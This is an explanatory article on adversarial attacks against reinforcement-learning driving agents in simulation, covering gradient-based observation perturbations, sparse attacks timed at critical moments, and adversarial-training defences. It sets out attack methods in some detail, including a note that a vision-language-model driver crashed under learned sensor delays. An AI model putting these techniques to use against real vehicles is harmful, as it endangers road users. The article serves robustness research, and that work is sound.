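# Defending learned agents against rare attacks at critical moments

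## Learned policies, attacks on their inputs, and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, energy management and driving. A small, deliberate change to what a trained agent observes can make it act badly. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which an attacker interferes with the agent while it learns. In most versions, the attacker interferes all the time. A real attacker may do better to wait, since a mistake that a driving agent can survive on an empty road would be fatal in front of an oncoming car. Research on defending agents against rare, well-timed attacks is recent, and most of the evidence comes from simulated driving.

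### A car turning left

One driving task recurs in this work, the unprotected left turn, in which a car must time its turn across oncoming traffic at an intersection without signals. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) set the task up in the traffic simulator SUMO, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from the same Beijing university, used it again. An episode, which is one complete run of the task, lasts at most 30 steps.

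At each step the agent receives an observation of 26 numbers. Two of them give the car's own speed and heading. The other 24 describe the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres, one in each of six directions, with four numbers apiece: distance, orientation, speed and direction of travel. The agent responds with an action, a single number between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by 7.6 m/s² to get the car's acceleration. The speed then changes by the rule

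vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 7.6 · aₜ · Δt

where aₜ is the action and Δt the length of a step. The agent does not steer. Its whole problem is when to go and how fast.

After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened:

rₜ = vₜ / vₘₐₓ − cₜ

Here vₘₐₓ is 15 m/s, and cₜ is 1 if the car collides at that step and 0 otherwise. The collision penalty reduces the reward by no more than spending one step at a standstill instead of at full speed, but a crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. Fan and colleagues trained a car with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm. It finished all 100 undisturbed test episodes without a collision and earned an average of 27.3 out of a possible 30.

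The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network with 26 inputs, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected sum of rewards over the episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wei and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward on the thirtieth step counts about three quarters as much as one of the same size on the first.

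Many learning algorithms also estimate a value function. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, define the value of a state as the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s

A car at the edge of the intersection with a wide gap in the traffic is in a high-value state. If the same car is halfway across and moving slowly, with another vehicle approaching fast, the value is low even though no penalty has yet arrived. The related Q-value is the expected reward for taking a particular action first and then following the policy, so it can show how much worse accelerating would be than braking at a given step.

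Soft actor-critic learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each entry records what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it got and what it observed next. In Wei and colleagues' set-up, the buffer holds up to a million entries, and each network update uses a batch of 64. The usual method draws each batch at random from the whole buffer, so common kinds of steps dominate what the policy learns.

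### Changing what the agent observes

An attacker can cause a crash with an observation perturbation, a small change to the numbers that reach the policy, made without moving the real vehicles. If s is the true observation and δ is the change, the policy acts on s + δ, and the traffic responds to the resulting action. The perturbation size, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any single number at one step. Wei and colleagues tested limits of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. For an input scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 is a twentieth of the range. For a speed with a maximum of 15 m/s, that would be 0.75 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

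Such small changes matter because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, shifts the output by ε · m · n. With 26 inputs, an average weight size of 0.5 and an ε of 0.05, the output moves by 0.65, about a third of the distance from full braking to full acceleration. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that over small distances a neural network behaves enough like a weighted sum for the same attack to work. The gradient takes the place of the weights, giving the direction and rate at which the output changes as each input rises.

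Suppose an oncoming vehicle is close and the policy's output is −0.8, which is hard braking. The attacker wants 1, full acceleration. Call the wanted action u and measure the miss by its square:

L(δ) = ( u − π(s + δ) )²

With no perturbation the miss is 1.8² = 3.24. The attacker computes the gradient of L for each of the 26 inputs, nudges every input a small distance α in the direction that shrinks the miss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats:

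δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, +ε )

Wei and colleagues ran 50 rounds with α equal to ε/50, so an input that moves the same way every round ends exactly at the limit. A quicker version takes a single step of full size. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted form of this version as one step of gradient descent towards the chosen output. Either version can fail, because ε may be too small to move the policy all the way to 1. Fan and colleagues say this is why their attacker often needed a second or third attempt.

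The calculation requires the network's weights or those of a substitute network. Perturbations computed on one network often fool another, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, so keeping the weights secret is weak protection.

### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training there are two learned rules, the car's policy π and the attacker's rule ν, which chooses the perturbation. The standard formulation is a max-min problem:

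max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ), δₜ = ν(sₜ), and no entry of δₜ exceeds ε

The inner minimum is the car's reward under the attacker that reduces it the most for a given policy. The outer maximum is over policies, and its solution is the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Nobody can solve this exactly for large networks, so researchers alternate between training the car against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed car. If the attacker never changed, the car could learn to counter only that attacker's behavior.

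This formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain always equals the car's loss. That is mathematically convenient, but because the car's reward is mostly for speed, the attacker can gain more by harmlessly stopping the car than by making it crash. A car held at a standstill for all 30 steps earns nothing, whereas one that drives flat out and crashes on the fifteenth step still collects 14 points, ignoring discounting. Fan and colleagues rejected the zero-sum reward for this reason, and *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes the same objection, that such an attacker may reduce efficiency or comfort instead of causing accidents.

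Fan and colleagues' results support this, though they do not draw the comparison. They attacked a soft actor-critic car at every step, with one attacker pushing it towards randomly chosen actions and another pushing it towards a crash. With single-step perturbations, the car earned almost the same reward under both attackers, 17.2 and 17.0. The two attacks therefore look equally bad if judged only by lost reward, but the car collided in 47% of episodes under the first and 94% under the second.

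The alternative is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Wei and colleagues keep the car's reward as speed minus a collision penalty but reward the attacker only for collisions, so the attacker gains nothing by slowing the car down unless this helps to cause a crash. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a zero-sum attacker almost always does best by pushing at full strength, and adds a bonus for gentle disturbances so that the attacker looks for the weakest push that still causes a failure. An exact solution of the zero-sum game would guarantee the car a minimum reward against any attacker within the same limits. Separate rewards lose this guarantee, because the attacker is no longer looking for the car's lowest reward. The trade seems a good one for a car, since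 the worst outcome is a crash and not a slow journey.

### History: from image classifiers to robots

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. On pictures of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of images after a single-step gradient perturbation. When they trained the same kind of network with equal weight on clean images and freshly perturbed ones, the error fell to 17.9%. In control runs that used random noise of the same maximum size, the error stayed at 86% to 90%, so the training perturbations had to be the ones an attacker would choose.

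In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its general form as a min-max problem, in which an inner attack maximises the classifier's error and outer training minimises it. They approximated the inner part with a gradient attack of many small steps. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. However, a classifier handles each image separately, so an error on one has no effect on the next and the timing of an attack hardly matters. A driving agent's error changes where the car is, and therefore everything the agent observes afterwards.

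Researchers applied these attacks to policies in the same year. One obstacle was that nobody had labelled each frame of a game with the correct action. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool for learned policies, describes the solution of treating the policy's preferred action as correct and pushing the policy away from it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an ε of only 0.001 cut scores on Atari video games by half or more in many cases. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that gradient perturbations were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on the game Pong.

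Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made the attacker a second learning agent. They wanted policies trained in simulation to cope with masses and friction that differ from the simulator's, rather than with deliberate attacks, and they treated every such difference as an extra force on the robot. Their adversary therefore applied forces to the robot's body at every step, for example to a hopping robot's foot, and did not change the robot's observations. Its reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed, and the two trained in alternation, as described above.

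Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simulated robots and trained 50 policies for each. In tests without an adversary, the best adversarially trained two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best from ordinary training, and a running robot called HalfCheetah scored 5,444 against 5,093. On the other three tasks, the best policies were level or ordinary training was slightly ahead. Clean performance, meaning how well an agent does when nobody attacks it, had therefore not suffered much. The adversarially trained robots also held up better when the researchers changed the mass or friction. They noted that if the adversary is too strong, the robot never manages the task and learns nothing useful. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) lists the same problem among the approach's known weaknesses, since the adversary can learn faster than the agent and make training unstable.

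### Three steps out of thirty

Wei and colleagues adopted the alternating scheme from Pinto and colleagues, but not the adversary that pushes at every step, because earlier experiments had shown that an attacker doesn't need to act that often. Fan and colleagues had trained attackers that could leave most of an episode alone, and tested them on cars trained with four different learning algorithms. The attackers perturbed about three steps per episode on average, and in most cases around 90% of the episodes ended in a collision. None of the cars had faced an attacker in training, so the results show how vulnerable an unprepared policy is, but not how much preparation would help.

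Suppose the attack budget, the largest number of steps at which the attacker may interfere, is three. There are 4,060 ways to pick three steps out of thirty, but many must be nearly harmless, because the danger lies in the few seconds when the car is crossing the other lane. The defender has to decide what the car should train on, and each of four options has a drawback. Ordinary training never includes a false observation. Training under constant attack makes all thirty observations false, although 27 of them will be true in a real attack. If the training attacks fall on three random steps, the car gets most of its practice against them while it is approaching the junction or has already left it. If the training attacker learns to pick its moments as a real one would, nine tenths of the data in the replay buffer contains no attack.

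## Sparse attacks and critical moments

An attacker who may touch only three steps out of thirty has to decide when to interfere and what to make the agent observe. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put both decisions into one optimisation problem, and later work on sparse attacks has mostly kept its form. For an episode of L steps, the attacker looks for

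min over b₁ … b_L and δ₁ … δ_L, of E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L ]

where the agent acts on sₜ + bₜ · δₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

The switch bₜ is 1 if the attacker adds the perturbation δₜ to the agent's observation at step t, and 0 if the agent observes the truth. Γ (gamma) is the attack budget, which is much smaller than L. The attacker tries to minimise the agent's rewards. Fan and colleagues kept the switches and the budget for their driving task, but capped each perturbation at ε and had the attacker maximise collisions instead.

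An episode of 30 steps allows 2³⁰ settings of the switches, more than a billion, but a budget of three attacks leaves only a few thousand. Each setting still needs its own perturbations, and a false observation at step 10 changes where the car is at step 11, so the attacker cannot judge the steps one at a time. Lin and colleagues note that the problem grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and they split it in two rather than solve it exactly. They use a simple score to decide when to attack, then a gradient method to search for a perturbation that makes the agent take the action it ranks lowest.

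The task itself does not limit how often the attacker can act. Lin and colleagues justify the budget by stealth, since an agent or its operator is more likely to notice constant false observations. That is plausible, but their experiments count attacked steps and do not include a detector. A budget could also represent an attacker with only brief access to the car's sensors.

### Other ways to limit an attack

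Several other attacks are limited in some way but are not sparse in this sense. One kind strikes at random or at fixed intervals. Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, perturbed one frame in every N. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this still meant attacking about 120 states per episode, because the attacker did not try to pick the moments that mattered. Random timing is a fair model of a faulty sensor but a poor model of an opponent.

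An attack can also be sparse across the inputs instead of across time. Schott and colleagues list several ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, which is what ε limits here. The L₀ norm is the count of numbers that change. An attacker with a small L₀ allowance might falsify only the distance and speed of the vehicle in front at all 30 steps, for a total of 60 false numbers. Altering all 26 inputs at three steps produces a similar total, 78, but the car still receives correct inputs at the other 27 steps.

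A third possibility is a total allowance that the attacker can divide up freely:

size(δ₁) + size(δ₂) + … + size(δ_L) ≤ B

With a total budget of B = 0.15, the attacker could use 0.05 on each of three steps or 0.005 on each of thirty, whereas a limit of three attacked steps would rule out the second option. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2020) used total budgets of this kind. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) describes the 2020 attack as altering the agent's actions and distributing the changes over both the parts of an action and the steps of the episode.

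Lin and colleagues also proposed an attack that is not sparse. It steers the agent to a state the attacker has chosen by falsifying every observation along the way, using a learned model that predicts upcoming video frames. On three of five games, it reached the target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead. The attacker must succeed many times in a row, whereas a sparse attacker needs only a few steps where a single error is enough to do damage.

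### What makes a moment critical

A critical moment is a step at which a wrong action greatly raises the chance of serious failure. To make this precise, let F(s, a) be the probability that the episode ends in a serious failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. The criticality of the state is then

C(s) = max over a of F(s, a) − F(s, π(s))

Suppose a car is halfway across the oncoming lane. The chance of a crash is 5% if it follows its policy and 90% if it takes the worst possible action. The criticality is the difference, 0.85. Now suppose the car has stopped in the lane and another vehicle is too close to miss it. The chance of a crash is 95% whatever the car does, so the criticality is almost zero. The moment is extremely dangerous, but an attacker can do little to make a crash more likely. In practice, the maximum covers only the actions that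 an attacker can induce with a perturbation within ε.

Measuring F directly would require simulating many continuations for every action at every step. Attackers have instead used signals that take less computation, and these differ considerably in what they identify.

Kos and Song used the agent's own value estimate to time attacks. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the attacker strikes when the value is above a threshold. A high value means that the agent has much to lose, but not that one wrong action would lose it. The value is high at the edge of the junction, where a false observation may only delay the car briefly, and low in the middle of a narrow escape, where the next action may decide whether the car crashes. The value also falls simply because fewer steps remain in the episode. A car at full speed can expect about 26 discounted points with 30 steps to go and fewer than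 10 with ten to go, so a fixed threshold favours the approach to the junction over the crossing. The test may suit a game in which the value rises just before the agent scores, but for collisions it seems to select the wrong moments.

Lin and colleagues looked instead at how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the attacker strikes when c(s) reaches a threshold β. The reasoning is that an agent with no preference must expect all actions to turn out about equally well. One example comes from Pong, a table-tennis game in which the agent moves a paddle up and down. At step 25 of one episode, the ball was far from the paddle, c(s) was small, and a perturbation had no effect on the score. At step 84, the ball was about to arrive and the agent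 strongly preferred to move up. A perturbation made it move down instead, and the paddle missed the ball.

Some agents learn Q-values instead of probabilities. Lin and colleagues convert these with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power Q/T. The result depends heavily on the temperature T, which they set to 1. For Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.58 when T is 1 and 0.07 when T is 10. Multiplying all rewards in a game by ten would widen the gap, much as lowering T does, so a threshold that works in one game is of little use in another.

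They tried the test on five Atari games with agents trained by two learning algorithms. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. This was the first clear sign that most perturbations in a constant attack don't help the attacker. However, a quarter of an episode is still a large share, and the attacker can't set the number of attacked steps in advance because β controls it only indirectly.

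Sun and colleagues proposed to predict the damage itself. Their attacker first trains a model that takes a state and an action and forecasts the next state. At each step, it forecasts where the agent will be M steps later if left alone, and where it will be if a false observation makes it take some other action for the next N steps. The agent's own policy supplies all the remaining actions in both forecasts. A function T then scores how bad a state is, and the attacker strikes if the difference is large enough:

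| T(forecast with attack) − T(forecast without) | > Δ

For a car in the racing simulator TORCS, T was the distance from the middle of the road, N was 1 and M was 3. The attacker compared 200 steering angles at every step. In one episode, no angle would have done much harm at step 36, but at step 64 one would have put the car in serious danger by step 67. When Sun and colleagues carried out the attacks in the simulator, they found that the forecasts had identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

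This test is the closest to the definition of C(s) because it compares the outcomes of a wrong action and the usual one. It also requires the most from the attacker, who must define harm for each task. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid having to define it by using the agent's reward as the measure, but their reward forecasts became inaccurate further into the future.

The remaining approach trains a second agent to find the critical moments. At each step, Sun and colleagues' attacker outputs a number that determines whether it attacks and a target action for the victim. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and it may not exceed its attack budget. It needs no forecasting model or measure of harm. Li and colleagues trained a similar trigger with only two choices, attack or wait. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty for attacking. Half of the attacker's reward depended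 on how far the victim's score fell, and the other half on the share of attacks that changed an action minus the share of steps attacked.

Attacking more steps did not always do more damage. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, Li and colleagues report that an attack on 56% of the steps lowered the agent's score to −9.4, while an attack on 4% of the steps lowered it to −11.4. The triggers for these attacks transferred poorly between games. On Li and colleagues' own measure of attack quality, which has a maximum of 1, a trigger trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 there, 0.10 on Boxing and 0.04 on Pong.

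A learned trigger also shows the defender only where one particular attacker succeeded. A step where the trigger doesn't fire may be harmless, or the attacker may never have learned to exploit it. The predicted-damage test at least applies the same criterion to every step.

### A strong preference on a straight road

Sun and colleagues ran the preference gap and predicted damage on the same TORCS car, and found the gap test spending many of its attacks where they did no harm. The test needs a list of separate actions, so they trained a policy that chose among seven steering angles. (The left-turn car of the previous section outputs a single continuous number, and the gap test does not apply to it at all.)

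Some invented probabilities show what can go wrong. On a straight road, the policy might give 0.94 to steering straight ahead and 0.01 to each of the other six angles, so the gap is 0.93. At the entrance to a left-hand bend, it might give 0.5 to a moderate left turn, 0.3 to a slightly sharper one, and 0.04 to each of the other five angles. Either left turn would get the car round the bend, so the policy divides its probability between them, and the gap is only 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker would attack on the straight but not at the bend.

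On the straight, however, one step of wrong steering moves the car slightly to the side, and the car steers back over the next few steps. The same error at the bend can take it off the road, so ranking the two moments by predicted damage reverses their order and puts the bend first.

The strong preference on the straight comes from the reward. Sun and colleagues' car earned

r = speed · cos(angle) − speed · distance from the middle

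At a speed of 50, a car that is centred and pointing straight ahead earns 50 points per step. If it turns 10 degrees and drifts 0.1 off the middle, it earns about 44. At a speed of 20, the same deviation reduces the reward by just over 2 points. Steering straight therefore affects the reward more at higher speeds, and the car is fastest where the road is straight. Sun and colleagues attribute the wasted attacks to this, because the agent can gain more reward on those steps and so has a strong preference even though the steps are not critical. In the episode they plotted, the gap test mainly selected steps 65 to 95, where the car was going straight, while selection by predicted damage favoured steps 105 to 135, near a corner.

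An attacker using the gap test had to attack about 80 of 400 steps to do as much harm as one using predicted damage did in a single step. The difference was smaller in the games, where the gap test needed six steps to predicted damage's two in Pong, and five to two in Breakout. In these games, the agent has a strong preference when the ball reaches the paddle, which is also when an error loses the point, so the gap test has fewer chances to pick the wrong moment. The learned trigger needed three steps in each game, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its lack of knowledge about the task. On four simulated robots, it needed between one and five steps.

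Sun and colleagues criticise the gap test because it covers only the current step. This is fair when the test uses a policy's probabilities, but less so when it uses Q-values, which already estimate the reward over all later steps. A more serious problem is that both versions measure lost reward, which is nearly the same as failure in a game but not for the driving agents.

### Attacks on simulated drivers

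Fan and colleagues applied a learned trigger to the left-turn task. Their attacker observes the car's 26 inputs, the number of attacks it has left, and the action the car is about to take. Fan and colleagues ended each training episode as soon as the attacks ran out, so that the attacker's training data would not fill up with steps at which it could not attack.

One of their drivers was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Under single-step perturbations, it collided in 96% of 100 test episodes, with an average of 2.5 attacked steps. When the attacker had to strike at every step, it collided in 98%, with an average of 17.4 attacked steps. This average is below 30 because a crash ends the episode. The difference of two collisions in 100 episodes is well within chance, so about 15 more perturbations per episode gave the attacker no measurable benefit.

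The constant attack was sometimes weaker than the sparse one. Against the soft actor-critic driver, with perturbations computed iteratively, the sparse attacker caused collisions in 98% of episodes and the constant attacker in 79%. A sparse attacker can wait for the car to drive normally into a dangerous position, but a constant attacker has to bring it there through false observations, some of which will not have the intended effect.

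The PPO driver collided in 10% of episodes even without an attack, so Fan and colleagues' best evidence comes from FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving, which collided in only 2%. Attacking an average of 2.8 steps raised that rate to 94%, so learning to avoid ordinary hazards had not protected this driver from attack. All the drivers had trained for only 12,000 steps, or about 400 full-length episodes, and a more experienced driver might have done better.

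Fan and colleagues also used the FNI-RL driver to test whether a larger budget changes the attacker's behaviour. They trained attackers with budgets from 5 to 10. The average number of attacked steps stayed between 2.6 and 3.6 with no upward trend, while the collision rate rose from 86% to 94%. This suggests that the left turn contains only about three steps worth attacking, and that the attacker doesn't attack more steps just because its budget allows it. The extra budget may have helped during training by giving the attacker more chances to find a crash.

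With the same driver and single-step perturbations, the collision rate also rose with traffic, from 64% in light traffic to 96% in heavy traffic. A false observation cannot cause a collision if no other vehicle is near, so an emptier road has fewer critical moments.

Fan and colleagues summarise their results as "attack efficiency", the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05 · n), where n is the average number of attacked steps. By this measure the sparse attack on the PPO driver scores 0.85 and the constant attack 0.41. The size of this gap depends on the factor of 0.05, which they chose themselves. With 0.01, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.82. They describe an attacker who doesn't know the driver's weights or gradients, but both of their methods for computing perturbations require gradients, either from the driver's network or from a substitute.

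The same Beijing group found that attackers of this kind are hard to train. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) set a budget of four and an ε of 0.05, and trained five attackers for each driver, each from a different random start. Some attackers learned alone. Others also received guidance from a network trained to imitate earlier successful attacks, and this guidance faded as the attacker improved. The second task was merging onto a main road from a slip road. TD3 is another common learning algorithm.

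| Driver and task | Collisions, unguided attacker | Collisions, guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| Soft actor-critic, left turn | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Soft actor-critic, merging | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% | 56.0% |

The guidance helped on the left turn, made no real difference against two of the merging drivers, and made the attack on the third less effective. The nine-point gain against the PPO driver is smaller than the spread between attackers that differed only in their random start. On the left turn, a tester who trained only the unguided attackers would have concluded that the TD3 driver crashes in two episodes out of five, when another attacker with the same budget could make it crash in four out of five. It is therefore poor evidence of a driver's safety that one attacker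 caused few crashes.

The unguided attackers in this experiment reached a collision rate of 54.7%, even though they trained for 512,000 steps. Much the same method had reached 96% against a PPO driver a year earlier. This experiment used a different driver, which almost never crashed when it wasn't attacked, and the two papers' settings were not identical. The very high collision rates in *Less is More* may therefore not be typical of other drivers.

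*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) studied attack timing in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, using a different kind of false observation. The cars received a camera image and numbers for speed and route. The attack, called the Split Temporal Adversary, replaces either the image or the numbers with the version from ten steps earlier. Both parts of the observation are genuine, but they come from different moments. The attacker could do this on up to 30 steps of an episode that lasted at most 50.

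A PPO driver collided in 6.8% of episodes without an attack and in 35.6% with the learned attacker, which used 24 steps on average. When Xiong and Chang instead applied delays at random times, using about 29 steps, the driver collided in 4% of episodes if the delays affected one randomly chosen input and in 12% if they affected both at once. With an attacker that learned when to add noise to the observations, the driver collided in 16.8%.

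This comparison with random timing is valuable because *Less is More* lacks one; its random attack randomises the action but not the timing. Timing may not explain the whole difference, though. An attacker that strikes 29 times in 50 steps will rarely miss a critical moment altogether, and the learned attacker may also have benefited from choosing which input to delay or from delaying several steps in a row. Xiong and Chang also tested a driver built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The driver collided in 62% of episodes under the learned attack and in at most 2% under random delays.

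### How rare are three steps in thirty?

The word "sparse" covers a wide range in these experiments.

| Attack | Task | Attacked steps | Share of the longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | Five Atari games | not fixed | 25% on average |
| Preference gap (Sun and colleagues) | TORCS | 80 of 400 | 20% |
| Predicted damage (Sun and colleagues) | TORCS | 1 of 400 | 0.25% |
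| Learned trigger (Fan and colleagues) | Left turn, PPO | 2.5 of 30 | 8% |
| Guided trigger (Fan, Lei and Chang) | Left turn, PPO | 3.1 of 30 | 10% |
| Learned delays (Xiong and Chang) | CARLA, PPO | 24 of 50 | 48% |

The delay attack in CARLA is well timed but not sparse, because it takes up half the episode. The left-turn figures also somewhat understate the share of steps attacked, because most of the attacked episodes ended early. Judging by the car's average speed and reward, an episode under Fan and colleagues' attack lasted about 18 steps, so the attacked share is nearer to one in seven.

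An attack on a tenth of the steps in a short episode is not rare. The researchers also chose the episode, which consists of a single dangerous manoeuvre with a few steps on either side. If a car made one decision per second, an hour's drive would have 3,600 steps, and three attacked steps would be one in 1,200. A longer drive might make the attacker's task easier in one respect, because it offers more junctions to choose from. But the attack would be harder to learn, because an attacker rewarded only for a crash would have to search a much longer sequence to find out what causes one. Fan and colleagues leave longer drives to future work.

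The TORCS attack, which used a single step in 400, is the best evidence that a truly rare attack can succeed. The attacker had a forecasting model and a hand-made measure of harm, and the car's only task was to stay on the road. Nobody has yet shown the same for a car in traffic over a long journey. An attacker seems to need only a few steps to cause a crash, between one and four in most of these experiments. The share of the agent's experience that those steps make up depends on the length of the episode and can be arbitrarily small.

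### Critical moments depend on the policy

Whether a moment is critical depends on the policy π as well as on where the car is, for example in the middle of a junction. In the definition above, F(s, π(s)) depends on what the agent would do at this step, and F(s, a) depends on how well it recovers afterwards. A driver that brakes quickly after an error makes the error less serious. The policy also determines which wrong actions a perturbation within ε can produce and which states the car reaches. A driver that waits for a wider gap, for instance, is seldom in the oncoming lane with another vehicle close by.

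The tests also depend on the agent's policy. Lin and colleagues compute their preference gap from the policy's probabilities, so two agents in the same state can get different scores. Sun and colleagues forecast damage by running the agent's policy after the false step, so replacing the policy changes the predicted damage even if the road and the traffic stay the same.

The driving results are consistent with this. In one comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the attacker direct control of the car's action at the steps it chose, which removes any difference in how easily a perturbation deceives each network. The PPO and soft actor-critic drivers both crashed every time, but the attacker took over for an average of 1.6 steps with PPO and 3.9 with soft actor-critic. Some of the difference may come from how well each attacker had learned.

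Xiong and Chang found that changing the driving agent could reverse which of two attacks was more effective. They trained both agents without an attacker. The PPO agent was more vulnerable to well-timed delays (35.6%) than to well-timed noise (16.8%). DARRL, a driving method meant to resist false observations, was more vulnerable to the noise (32.2%) than to the delays (18.6%).

Retraining a driver changes its policy, so its critical moments can move. Suppose the original driver tends to brake in the middle of the oncoming lane when a false observation shows an obstacle ahead. The critical steps are then those of the crossing. If the defender trains the driver to keep going once it has started, a false obstacle in the middle of the lane has little effect. But the driver is also less likely to stop if it has set off by mistake, which makes the decision to leave the line more dangerous than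 before. An attacker who can also retrain would look for the new weak point there.

None of these experiments directly measured such a shift in the critical moments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their game-playing agents against the learned trigger and attacked them again, but reported the agents' scores and not the timing of the attacks. A defender who builds a list of critical moments from one version of a policy would have to recheck it after every round of training.

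## Training under constant attack

The best-known methods for making a policy robust prepare it for a perturbation of up to ε at every step, rather than looking for critical moments. The reasoning is that a policy able to withstand a constant attack can also withstand a sparse one. This is true for an exact solution of the max-min problem, since an attacker who is allowed to perturb all thirty steps can also leave 27 of them alone. But the argument doesn't limit how much the car gives up for this robustness, and the methods in use only approximate the exact solution.

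### Smoothness penalties

Zhang and colleagues proposed one of the standard methods in 2020. It adds a penalty to the training loss when a small change in the observation could produce a large change in the action. For a driver whose action is a single number, the penalty can take the form

average over steps s in the batch, of max over δ, of ( π(s) − π(s + δ) )²

where no entry of δ exceeds ε. For each step in the batch, the training algorithm looks for the perturbation that moves the action furthest, then adjusts the network's weights to shrink that movement. The assumption of constant attack lies in the average, which gives a step on the empty approach the same weight as one in the oncoming lane. If three steps in thirty are critical, nine tenths of the terms concern steps where an attacker would gain little.

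A smooth policy can still be dangerous. A car that accelerates fully whatever it observes has a smoothness penalty of zero, and only the ordinary training loss discourages this behavior. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, with the example of an agent that has two routes home. The routes are equally good without an attack, but one passes close to a bomb. On that route a tiny change of action can be fatal, so a penalty that keeps the change small may not help, and the agent needs to learn the other route. Liang and colleagues add that smoothness penalties brought provable robustness in some Atari games but may not reliably improve the worst case in tasks with continuous actions, such as driving.

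### Learned attackers and worst-case values

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues added a learned attacker. If the agent's policy stays fixed, finding the strongest attack on it is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Their method, Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA), alternates between training the agent and the attacker, as Pinto and colleagues did, but the attacker falsifies the agent's observations instead of applying forces. The attacker can again perturb any number of steps.

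Schott and colleagues warn that an agent that trains for too long against one attacker forgets how to handle earlier ones. The attacker also needs its own experience of the task, which Liang and colleagues say doubles the training required. They also found signs of overfitting in a simulated two-legged walker trained with a refinement of ATLA, which hopped on one leg to keep its reward high under attack.

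Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR-RL, estimates the damage of the strongest attack without training an attacker. Let A(s) be the set of actions that some perturbation within ε can induce in state s. The worst-case value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′), of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. An ordinary Q-value would use the policy's own action at s′, but this one uses the worst action that an attacker could induce. The same minimum applies at the step after that, and at every later step, so the formula assumes an attack that never stops.

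The method finds A(s) by computing bounds on the network's output, layer by layer. The calculation is short for a policy that is a weighted sum. In the earlier example with 26 inputs, an attacker could move the output by 0.65, so if the car is braking at −0.8, A(s) runs from −1 to −0.15. The attacker can weaken the braking from 6.1 to 1.1 m/s² but cannot make the car accelerate. For a deep network, the computed range is somewhat too wide, so the estimate is pessimistic.

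An estimate for sparse attacks would also have to keep track of k, the number of attacks left:

Qₖ(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · min( Qₖ(s′, π(s′)), min over a′ in A(s′), of Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ) ]

At s′ the attacker either waits and keeps all k attacks, or strikes and has k − 1 left. Once k reaches zero, it can only wait. The resulting estimate can differ greatly from WocaR-RL's. Suppose a false observation at any of the thirty steps reduces the car's reward by 0.3 points. Ignoring discounting, the WocaR-RL estimate subtracts 9 points, whereas an estimate for three attacks subtracts 0.9. Training on the larger figure pushes the policy to guard against many small losses that a sparse attacker could never inflict together.

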